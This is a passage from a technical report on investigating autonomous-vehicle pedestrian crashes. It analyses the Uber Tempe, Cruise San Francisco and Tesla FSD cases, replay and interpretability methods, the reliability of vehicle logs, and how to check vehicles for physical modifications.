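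Even a real error in one module may not have caused the collision. Wang and colleagues took 100 uneventful simulated drives and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. Medium-sized errors, such as predicted positions up to half a meter off, caused failures in 6 to 17 percent of drives, depending on the module. Very large errors caused failures in 19 to 45 percent. Collisions also often followed errors in more than one module. When the team ran two existing test tools, 47 of 98 failures from one and 190 of 265 from the other were not due to a single faulty module.

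The outside reconstruction helps even when software searches for the fault. Zheng and colleagues' tool picked the right module for eight of nine real bugs when it had a reconstructed traffic scene, but for only three with the numerical records alone. Nine bugs are too few for a reliable accuracy figure, and all the failures occurred in simulation within five seconds of the fault.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 robotics bugs in which failures often spanned several components although the fix was in one file. An investigator who traces a failure through five components should therefore not assume that there are five bugs.

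### The Tempe crash, link by link

Uber's 2018 test vehicle ran unfinished software that the company later changed, so the crash is poor evidence about current systems. But the NTSB published an unusually detailed record of the crash, so it is a good case for practicing the method.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No predicted path; not in the SUV's way |
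| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and traveling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Traveling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around her |
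| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The radar first detected the pedestrian when she was about 350 feet (107 meters) from the SUV. The log stops matching the real scene at classification, because the software never labeled her a pedestrian.

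Each time the software changed her label, it lost her tracking history and predicted her path from its assumptions about the new label. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It could assign a vehicle or bicycle the goal of traveling along its lane, so the prediction was still wrong when a label lasted long enough to build up some history. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing midblock. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept detecting someone as a pedestrian and measured their movement.

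The planning error followed from the prediction. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to pass to the right of an object it treated as stationary, but the pedestrian was walking from left to right, so the plan steered toward where she was going. The plan was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

The software then treated the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as needing braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³ to prevent a collision. This triggered the one-second delay. The SUV lost about 5 mph before impact, but it had been slowing for a planned right turn. Someone who looked only at the speed record could mistake this for a reaction to the pedestrian. The NTSB could not determine whether the gentle slowdown began before the operator took over.

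The delay is the most conspicuous flaw, but removing it alone would have helped less than one might expect. At 1.2 seconds, the SUV was about 22 meters from the point of impact, according to the speeds in the table. Under Uber's jerk limit, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up to full strength. If it had started at once, the speed lost before impact would have been roughly:

½ × 5 × 1.23² ≈ 3.8 m/s, or 8.5 mph

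The SUV would still have hit her at about 35 mph, or closer to 30 mph if the braking had built on the slowdown already under way. With no delay and the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the SUV would have hit her at about 22 mph.

Under the original limits, the SUV needed about 41 meters to stop, so braking had to start about 2.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software still predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the next lane. By the time the software recognized the danger, the SUV could no longer stop within those limits.

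"Perception failed" is therefore too coarse a finding. It covers the wrong labels and the lost tracking history but omits the failure to assign her a goal of crossing, the delay and the jerk limit. A company might also respond by buying better sensors, although radar and lidar had both detected her. Uber instead changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing midblock, removed the delay, and permitted hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact.

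The NTSB could use Volvo's factory modules to confirm only the SUV's motion. Volvo's own detection system was off, so investigators had no second record of how software classified the pedestrian.

#### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the inattention of the operator, who was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

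Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to counter automation complacency. The NTSB attributed all three failings to Uber's poor safety culture. The pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight also contributed.

Most of the evidence against Uber came from outside the software. The company had no safety division, and in the fall of 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one. Its cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the video. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

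The operator in the crash had looked down for 34 percent of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed her earlier videos. Uber's vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators said they regularly encountered people crossing midblock, so Uber could have foreseen the danger.

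By April 2026, the NTSB had completed only one other investigation of an ADS, involving a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas in 2017. Its two open cases concern Waymo robotaxis. The robotaxi in the Santa Monica case had nobody inside, so investigators cannot attribute the strike to an inattentive onboard operator. When a privately owned car with partial automation hits a pedestrian, investigators can examine the driver's role but often have far less data.

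### Replay and its limits

Engineers can use replay to test whether a suspected error mattered. They load the software build, settings, maps and sensor calibration from the day of the crash, then run the recorded sensor data through the software. The result should match the original log. If it does not, they need to find out why before they try anything else.

Engineers then change one thing, rerun the data, and restore the original before making the next change. For Tempe, one run would keep the tracking history when the label changed, another would allow for midblock crossings, and another would remove the delay. Engineers should also test combinations, because two changes together might prevent a crash that neither would prevent alone.

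After the crash, Uber simulated it with software from September 2018, but did not isolate the changes in this way. In the simulation, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at about 88 meters, and predicted her crossing. It began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. This suggests that the new software would have prevented the crash, but does not show which change was responsible. The NTSB reported Uber's results without saying that it had repeated the test.

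*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic method, tested on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. The method first changes the scene, leaving the software alone, to find the object that triggered the accident. It then restores the scene and searches the software's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident.

In one example, a car stopped suddenly in a roundabout behind a red truck. Removing the truck prevented the stop. The software had estimated the need to brake at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, above its braking threshold of 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 also prevented the stop, but raising the speed limit did not.

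This shows that the threshold mattered, but not that 0.5 is a safe value. A car with a higher threshold might drive past a real red light. Engineers therefore have to test any proposed fix on other scenes before calling the old setting a defect.

Without the original images and sensor returns, engineers can replay prediction and planning but cannot test detection. Feng and colleagues rebuild the scene from recorded object positions, so a pedestrian the software never detected will be missing from it. Investigators can add her using outside evidence, but a simulated image may be easier or harder to recognize than the one the camera recorded.

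**The same data can produce different results.** *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose test results can change with small differences in processing time and message delays. Simulators add their own variation. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), 30 runs with identical settings gave different results even without simulated sensor noise. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that pedestrians in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, can move differently even when the tester fixes the random seed, which is meant to make runs repeatable. A study cited in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) found that a third of its CARLA driving scenarios were potentially unstable.

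Engineers should therefore run each version many times and report all the results. If the original software hits the pedestrian in 14 of 20 runs and the altered version does so in 11, the difference could easily be chance. A drop from 20 hits to 1 would be much stronger evidence that the alteration had an effect.

The choice of simulator can also affect whether a system fails a test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows one lane-keeping system failing in two simulators and succeeding in a third on the same road.

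The company may have replaced the software, the maps or the sensor calibration since the crash, and a newer version may no longer make the error. Investigators need an archived copy of the original build and some way to confirm that the car was running it.

Recorded data show the street only from the path the car took. If the altered software brakes at 7 m/s², the car should be 3.5 meters behind its recorded position after one second, and the recorded images would no longer match its cameras' view. Engineers therefore need a simulation from the first changed command onward, which requires assumptions about how everyone else would have reacted.

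Many simulations keep the other party on a fixed path. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) fixes the other vehicle's path, and in Volvo's simulations of its factory braking, the Tempe pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. She looked toward the SUV about a second before impact. If it had braked earlier, she might have stopped, hurried or turned back. Investigators can simulate several plausible reactions and report whether the result depends on them.

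### Systems trained end to end

An end-to-end system may never produce a list of objects with labels and predicted movements, so its log may show that the planned path continued through the pedestrian but not whether the software failed to detect her, misjudged her movement or gave too little weight to avoiding her.

Some end-to-end systems produce intermediate outputs, such as a map of occupied space. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* that these outputs give clues to what a model understands but little insight into its inner workings. If the map shows a person, the network had information about her, but the part that chose the path may not have used it.

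A more direct test is to edit the recorded images and run the model again. For the crossover, engineers could remove the woman from each frame and compare the planned paths. If the path is the same with and without her until 0.4 seconds before impact, she had no effect on the plan until then. The test can show when the system began to respond to her, but not whether it failed to detect her or failed to predict her movement. Engineers should also remove something irrelevant, such as a parked car across the street, to check that the editing itself does not change the path.

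Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, automate a similar search. They divide the images from six cameras into small regions and look for a set of regions, S, that accounts for the planned path. The score combines two tests:

F(S) = −λ₁ × (change in path when only S remains) + λ₂ × (change in path when S is removed)

The two λ values set the weight of each test. A high score means the model plans nearly the same path from S alone and a very different path without S. If the pedestrian's region scores low while the lane markings score high, the planned path probably depended on the road layout and very little on the pedestrian.

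They also tested whether the pattern of these regions could predict errors in three end-to-end planners. Using measures such as how strongly a planner relied on one small area or one camera, they separated planned paths that led to a collision from those that did not, with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measures based only on the number and arrangement of objects in the scene scored between 0.55 and 0.64.

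The result is useful for finding risky plans in a large collection of drives, but too weak to establish the cause of one crash. The collisions were also hypothetical, since the researchers compared planned paths with recorded traffic without having a car drive those paths.

Gagvani and colleagues trained a network called a sparse autoencoder to break the internal activity of a small, single-camera planner into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Groups of these features matched the intended route with 98.3 percent accuracy. Particular features responded when they changed a traffic light or stop sign in the image, and strengthening or weakening individual features changed the planned steering and braking.

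A less prominent result may matter more to a crash investigator: about two-thirds of the variation in the features depended only on the intended route and the car's past movement. The researchers measured this by combining different images, routes and past movements. The image accounted for 14.3 percent of the variation by itself and another 18.5 percent in combination with the other inputs. A planner like this could continue along its path partly because it was already moving that way. The method might help show this in a real case, but the researchers tested it on a planner much simpler than a commercial system.

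*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) found that end-to-end models can also rely on misleading patterns. For example, a model might have learned to slow for crosswalk markings instead of people. Engineers can test for this by showing the model an empty crosswalk and then a person on an unmarked road.

#### Written reasons

Some newer driving models generate a written reason, such as "slow for the pedestrian," before they plan a path. For an investigator, this text may not be a reliable record of why the car acted. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four such models by changing the written reason while keeping the images the same. They compared the effect on the path with that of a rewording that kept the meaning, and judged its size against the change caused by blanking the cameras.

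Alpamayo-1.5 was the model most sensitive to the meaning of its text, but rewriting its decision changed the path at most 19.5 percent as much as blanking the cameras did. Removing the text affected two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, more than reversing its meaning did.

When Alpamayo-1.5's text described a move to the left or right, its path matched that direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes in one set of drives. But AutoVLA's path depended little on the text, so even a reason that matches the car's movement may not have produced it.

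*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found a similar disconnect when it gave two models false reasons in a scene where a car was accelerating through a green light. One false reason was that the light had turned red and the car must brake at once. As long as the models had the camera images and the car's past movement, their planned paths barely changed.

Using a separate AI model to analyze the crash does not remove the problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) used videos of accidents with known causes to test models that interpret images and text. Hiding an object that had caused the accident changed the models' driving decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one. People changed their decisions only when the cause was hidden. A model like this might write a convincing account of the crossover's strike without identifying the cause, so investigators should treat its answer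 as a hypothesis to test by replay.

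## Whether the vehicle's own perception can judge the strike

When engineers replay a log or edit recorded images, they use the perception stack's own output to find out how the stack failed. The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023, in San Francisco is a good test of how far that output can be trusted to record, analyze or judge a collision, because the robotaxi misidentified the collision and then acted on the mistake.

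### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. In one, the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, examined Cruise's dealings with officials. In the other, which was published with heavy redactions, the engineering consultancy Exponent analyzed the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines from both reports.

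At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars accelerated toward the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman entered that crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | On the street | In the robotaxi's software |
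|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is at about 5.5 mph | Soon predicts that she will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | She is in the Nissan's lane | Predicted paths allow for a collision between her and the Nissan, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph | Holds the robotaxi at about 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Nissan is carrying her | Loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
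| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 meters ahead | Does not brake; speed is 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | She is directly ahead | Brakes and steers for "occupied space"; speed is 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side collision |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops on top of her | Prepares to pull over |
| 1.83 | It moves off and drags her, at up to 7.7 mph | Carries out the pull-over |
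| 5.8 | Her body is holding back a rear wheel | Detects mismatched wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops about 20 feet (6 meters) farther on | Has no pedestrian in its tracked objects |

The software classified the collision using the tracked position of the object the robotaxi had hit. By the time of impact, the robotaxi's body was hiding much of the woman from its lidar, so her tracked position was wrong.

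That error determined what the car did next. According to the recall document published by NHTSA, a Cruise vehicle would either stay in place or pull over after a collision, depending partly on which side of the car was hit. After a side collision, it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map was wrong about the edge of the lane, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, far too soon for anyone to intervene remotely.

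The car then stopped early because its wheel speeds didn't match. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 meters). Her lower legs were visible to the left-side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise's remote assistance workers, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within about five seconds, while it was still moving. Notes from Cruise's own interviews suggest that one saw the woman land on the hood and heard bumps, and that another saw the car pulling over. Neither spoke to Quinn Emanuel. The investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw (Fortune, 2024).

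Within minutes, the car had also sent a 14-second video that ended before the pull-over. Cruise gave the police a copy, and in return they let the company take the car away instead of impounding it. Overnight, senior staff focused on correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi without mentioning the Nissan. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the car's movement data that it had probably driven on with the woman underneath, and told colleagues. More than 100 employees knew by the time Cruise briefed officials later that morning, but the company kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian."

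Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event at the briefings and answer questions. At the NHTSA briefing, a bad internet connection kept interrupting the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although Cruise had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue" in its preparation notes. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon. Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day written reports, even though NHTSA asks for post-crash details under the Standing General Order, but included it in the 30-day report.

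California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Cruise of showing it only part of the video and suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise's staff said they had played the full version, but a forensic review could not determine whether they had. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. The firm had interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but none of the regulators.

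On November 7, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, including the chief executive, and the company then cut 24 percent of its workforce. By January 2024, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations, Smart Cities Dive reported.

### The stack as witness

The Nissan's driver had fled, the woman was badly injured and the robotaxi was empty, so its cameras provided the best account of the crash. The footage showed that the Nissan had hit her first, which the fire department's statement and early news reports omitted. NHTSA learned about the dragging from the full video, not from the people who briefed it.

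Some facts exist only in the system's own records. A street camera could have filmed the robotaxi stopping and driving on but could not have shown that the software had registered a side collision. That part of the log is also fairly credible because it counts against the company that held it.

But an investigator who had only the log's list of registered events would have placed the woman beside the car, when she was in front of it. The log is therefore weak evidence of where she was, even though it is strong evidence of what the software registered.

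The software's detections can also affect which data survive. The robotaxi made its short clips and gave the longer recording priority because it had registered a collision. If it had not registered the impact, there might have been no clip to send.

Outside evidence could fill some of these gaps. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, some of which showed a trail of blood along the car's path. A Cruise engineer also pointed out that anyone could tell the car had moved by comparing its video from before the impact with social media footage of where it finally stopped.

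In many crashes, the public cannot make such comparisons because the manufacturer holds the data and can ask NHTSA to keep parts of its reports confidential. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, described two US crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes, for reasons that Tesla redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raised the same problem. A redaction prevents outsiders from checking the data, but it does not mean that the data are wrong or that NHTSA has not seen them.

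The most serious crashes may also leave the manufacturer with no data. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automated reporting receives nothing if a crash destroys the car's telematics system.

### The stack as analyst

Vehicle data are very useful for reconstructing a sequence of events. Exponent could use them to time events in the Cruise crash to hundredths of a second. It also used the camera images to find when the woman touched the Nissan and when she separated from it. The software was still tracking her at the first moment, but no longer reliably at the second.

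Not every figure had such a check. The robotaxi estimated the Nissan's speed at 21.7 mph, so a number that could be used against the Nissan's driver came from the other car in the crash. Investigators should check a figure like this against street video before using it to blame anyone.

The robotaxi's own classification of the collision was also an analysis, and it failed for a reason that could affect other strikes. The car's body blocks its sensors' view of the area underneath the car and right next to the bumper, where every pedestrian strike ends. The object list may therefore be least reliable at the end of a strike, when it matters most.

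Data from outside the perception stack were more reliable there. The engineer who discovered the dragging at 3:45 a.m. did so from the car's direction and path, and the wheel sensors registered the resistance from the woman's body while the software's object list contained no pedestrian. An analyst, human or automated, should give these motion data more weight than the object list once a person is too close for the sensors to detect properly.

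### The stack as judge

Judging the strike requires a standard for what the car should have done, and the log does not contain one. Exponent's findings show how much the judgment depends on the standard chosen.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the woman completely by requesting braking 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that same moment, so a system that waited for her to land would have had to respond instantly. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. A system that treated that first collision as a reason to brake would have had this long to respond:

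2.9 − 0.78 ≈ 2.1 seconds

That is plenty of time for a computer to react. Yet Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and the redactions make Exponent's conclusion difficult to check.

A human driver would have had a harder task. Exponent assumed that people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver reacting to the Nissan's collision would therefore have braked between 0.9 seconds before the impact and 0.1 seconds after it. Only the quickest drivers would have met the 0.78-second deadline.

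Koopman objects that Exponent applies inconsistent standards, accepting the software's confident prediction that the woman would clear the car's lane in time, as if the car were an exceptionally capable driver, but excusing the late braking because a human would have braked late too. Koopman also argues that the car may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down, or take other necessary action, for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The robotaxi sped up by about 8 mph in the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane. The log proves the acceleration, but deciding whether it was careless requires a legal rule and a view of how a careful driver would have behaved.

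Choosing a "root cause" also involves judgment. Exponent said the root cause was that the software mistook the collision for a side collision, and called the map error a contributing factor, but avoiding either error would have prevented the dragging. The car would have made an emergency stop if the software had identified the collision correctly, and it would already have been in an acceptable place to stay if the map had been right. Koopman goes further back, to Cruise's decisions to remove the human safety driver and to let a car move after hitting something without waiting for remote approval, neither of which appears in a list of detections.

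These distinctions are easily lost. Cruise announced that its car had "unavoidably" struck the woman. Exponent listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor, but Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that Exponent had found the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident.

Software could still have a limited role in judging crashes. It can apply one rule consistently to thousands of incidents and pick out the ones that need a human investigator. But this works only if the vehicles and their manufacturer can reliably identify the crashes, and NHTSA's investigation of Tesla gives reasons to doubt that they can.

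### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four crashes in which Tesla's FSD was engaged and glare, fog or dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

That crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, when a Tesla hit a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her vehicle after a rear-end collision. The Tesla's driver had been struggling with sun glare and did not face charges, CBT News reported. A jury will not decide what FSD should have done, because Tesla has since settled a lawsuit over the crash (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*; Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*).

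The investigation concerns whether FSD can detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras. An empty road and a road hidden by glare can both produce an empty list of objects, so the system has to assess the quality of its own images to distinguish them. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and it added software that is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. Since FSD now relies only on cameras, that check has to use the same kind of images as the software it is checking.

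Suppose that, in strong glare, the detection software misses a pedestrian 20 percent of the time and the visibility check misses the glare 20 percent of the time. (These figures are invented.) If the two errors were independent, they would happen together in only 4 percent of cases:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

If the same washed-out image causes the system to miss both the pedestrian and the visibility problem, the two errors could happen together in up to 20 percent of cases. A log that shows neither is therefore much weaker evidence of a clear road than it looks.

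In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, and the agency planned to examine six more incidents, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

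Tesla started developing an update to the visibility check on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, an earlier warning might not have prevented the collision.

Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling prevented it from identifying and analyzing FSD crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting during part of the period. The nine crashes may therefore be an undercount, and they cannot show how often the visibility check fails.

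On July 2, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA asks which poor-visibility conditions the system cannot recognize, how long before each crash the last visibility alert came, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras. The document's contents are not public.

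An engineering analysis is the last investigative step before NHTSA decides what to do, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA extended the deadline to September 23 for eight requests, including those for the crash records and the radar document, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

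### Reducing dependence on the developer

Keeping raw sensor data, such as images, lets a person look for a pedestrian that the software missed. The Cruise video, for example, showed the woman's legs. Investigators also need the software's interpretation for comparison, so NHTSA has asked Tesla for crash videos with and without the software's annotations.

The recording has to be long enough. If the impact had been the trigger in the Cruise crash, the UN expert group's window of seven seconds on either side would have missed the woman entering the crosswalk and the last 1.8 seconds before the car's final stop.

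Longer recordings still cannot show what no sensor could detect. In bad glare, a person may be able to make out no more in the raw image than the software did. Investigators can check the conditions independently, since the date, time, place and direction of travel give the sun's position relative to the car.

A trigger that doesn't depend on perception, such as a jolt or unusual wheel movement, can save the data even when the software fails to detect a person. But the threshold has to be low enough to catch pedestrian strikes. The Cruise robotaxi's deceleration peaked at 1.17 g, too little to set off an ordinary crash recorder. The mismatched wheel speeds would have been a better trigger here.

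More sensitive triggers will also make the system save data after potholes and curbs, so it needs enough storage to keep these false alarms from overwriting data from a real crash. A trigger shows only that something happened, so investigators still have to determine what it was.

If the San Francisco police had impounded the robotaxi and been able to read its data, they would not have had to rely on a 14-second clip that left out the dragging. Early access for independent investigators would also help preserve the software configuration and the remote workers' communications. Koopman found no mention in the Cruise reports of a methodical procedure for preserving such evidence.

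Access alone does not make an investigator independent. Quinn Emanuel had unlimited access to Cruise's employees and documents, but it worked for Cruise and General Motors. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but covers none of General Motors'. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. His example is a statement that no other "Cruise employee" had looked at the data revealing the dragging before 3:45 a.m. The remote assistance workers were contractors, so the statement could be true even if they had seen the data.

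NHTSA is independent and can seek penalties if Tesla fails to answer properly, up to $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series of violations. But it depends on Tesla to find and explain the records, which is difficult if the company has not labeled its crashes consistently. Tesla can also ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, so the public may not learn what the regulator learns.

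An outside laboratory could use replay to test claims that now rest on the developer's word. It could run Tesla's updated visibility check on the recordings from all nine crashes to see whether the warnings come earlier, and on ordinary drives to count false alarms. The laboratory would still depend on Tesla for most of the recordings, software and hardware. Even if a warning came three seconds earlier, the replay could not show whether the driver would have looked up and braked.

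For the Cruise crash, a laboratory could correct the map and the woman's position separately to see whether either change would have kept the car still. That test would not determine whether Cruise should have required a person's approval before the car moved after a collision.

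## Finding physical modifications and testing their effect

Replay uses what the sensors recorded, so it cannot show what the crossover's radar would have detected through the original bumper cover. To learn whether the owner's changes mattered, investigators first identify how the car differs from its factory condition, then measure the effect of those differences on a test track.

### Comparing the car with its factory build record

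The manufacturer can use the vehicle identification number to supply a build record of the equipment it fitted, such as the wheel size, suspension type and sensors. The inspector checks the car against that record and measures the ride height at each wheel, the front-to-back tilt, the tire sizes, and the position and angle of each camera and radar. The inspector should do this before anyone recalibrates a sensor. Calibration tells the software where each sensor points, and a new calibration may overwrite the angles the car was using when it hit the woman.

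The car's load affects these measurements. Manufacturers usually require a full tank, correct tire pressures and no luggage during calibration, so that the car sits as it did when it left the factory, according to FenderBender's *ADAS calibrations* (2021). (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.) The inspector should therefore record the load as found, then measure the car again in the condition the manufacturer specifies.

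Part numbers can reveal differences that can't be seen from outside. McCarthy and Deans (2023), in *Calibration of advanced driver-assistance systems (ADASs) on modified vehicles*, a review for New Zealand's transport agency, note that a sensor's supplier can vary between versions of one model and change over time. Manufacturers also restrict which parts a repairer may use. *GM Bans Used And Aftermarket Parts From All ADAS Collision Repairs* (Carscoops, August 2026) reports one such rule. A part that breaks a manufacturer's rule deserves a closer look, but it may still have worked properly.

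Repair invoices help to date each change and may include a charge for calibration. If there is no such charge, the owner may have tried to get the vehicle calibrated and failed. Autobody News' *Modified Vehicles Pose Challenges for Meeting Federal Mandate to Restore ADAS* quotes three calibration businesses, two of which refuse modified vehicles. A record of a successful calibration doesn't prove that the sensor was aimed correctly. In tests of lane-keeping systems, TRL, the British research company where McCarthy and Deans work, deliberately placed the calibration target up to 150 mm out of position, and every calibration still completed with no warning light.

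A slightly misaligned sensor may also not trigger a fault code. If there is a code, any mileage or ignition count stored with it can show whether the fault came before the strike.

The inspector also has to distinguish modifications from repairs and crash damage. A snapped radar bracket with dirt or rust on the broken surface probably broke before the strike, while clean metal suggests recent damage. Damage from the strike should match where the woman's body hit the car. If the log shows that the camera's stored angle changed three weeks before the strike, on the date of a windshield invoice, the strike did not cause it.

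A repair can also be a modification, as when a shop replaces a cracked bumper cover with a thicker one from another supplier. The inspector should record which part is on the car, who fitted it and who chose it, because these facts may affect liability.

### How a change affects detection or stopping

A misaligned camera misplaces whatever it detects, and the error grows with distance. For a camera aimed 1 degree to one side, the error at 50 meters is:

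50 × tan 1° ≈ 0.87 meters

Suppose the car is 1.9 meters wide, so its path extends 95 cm on each side of its center line. A pedestrian 50 meters ahead stands 40 cm to the right of that line. If the error shifts her apparent position another 87 cm to the right, the software places her 1.27 meters from the line, 32 cm outside the path, and it may not brake. An error in the other direction could make the software place someone on the sidewalk in the car's path, causing a false alarm.

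The same misalignment matters less at short range. The woman in the crossover case came into view 21 meters ahead, where a 1-degree error shifts her measured position by about 37 cm. At her walking speed of 1.5 m/s, she would cover those 37 cm in about a quarter of a second.

**Windshields.** The camera often sits on a bracket attached to the windshield, so a new windshield can change its aim. Honda has reported cases in which calibration failed with aftermarket glass and worked after the shop fitted Honda's own. Huetter reported for the trade outlet Repairer Driven News that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, found a problem with a badly positioned bracket but no real problem with aftermarket glass itself.

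**Ride height.** Tilt usually matters more than height. Some cameras estimate distance from how far below the horizon a person's feet appear. If the crossover's camera was 1.30 meters above the road and the owner lowered the whole car by 40 mm, an estimate based on the old height would be only about 3 percent too long. But if he lowered only the front by 40 mm, on a car with 2.7 meters between its axles, the camera would tilt down by:

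arctan(0.04 / 2.7) ≈ 0.85°

At 21 meters, the woman's feet are about 3.5 degrees below the horizon. Without a correction for the tilt, the software would treat them as only 2.7 degrees below it and place her at:

1.30 / tan 2.7° ≈ 28 meters

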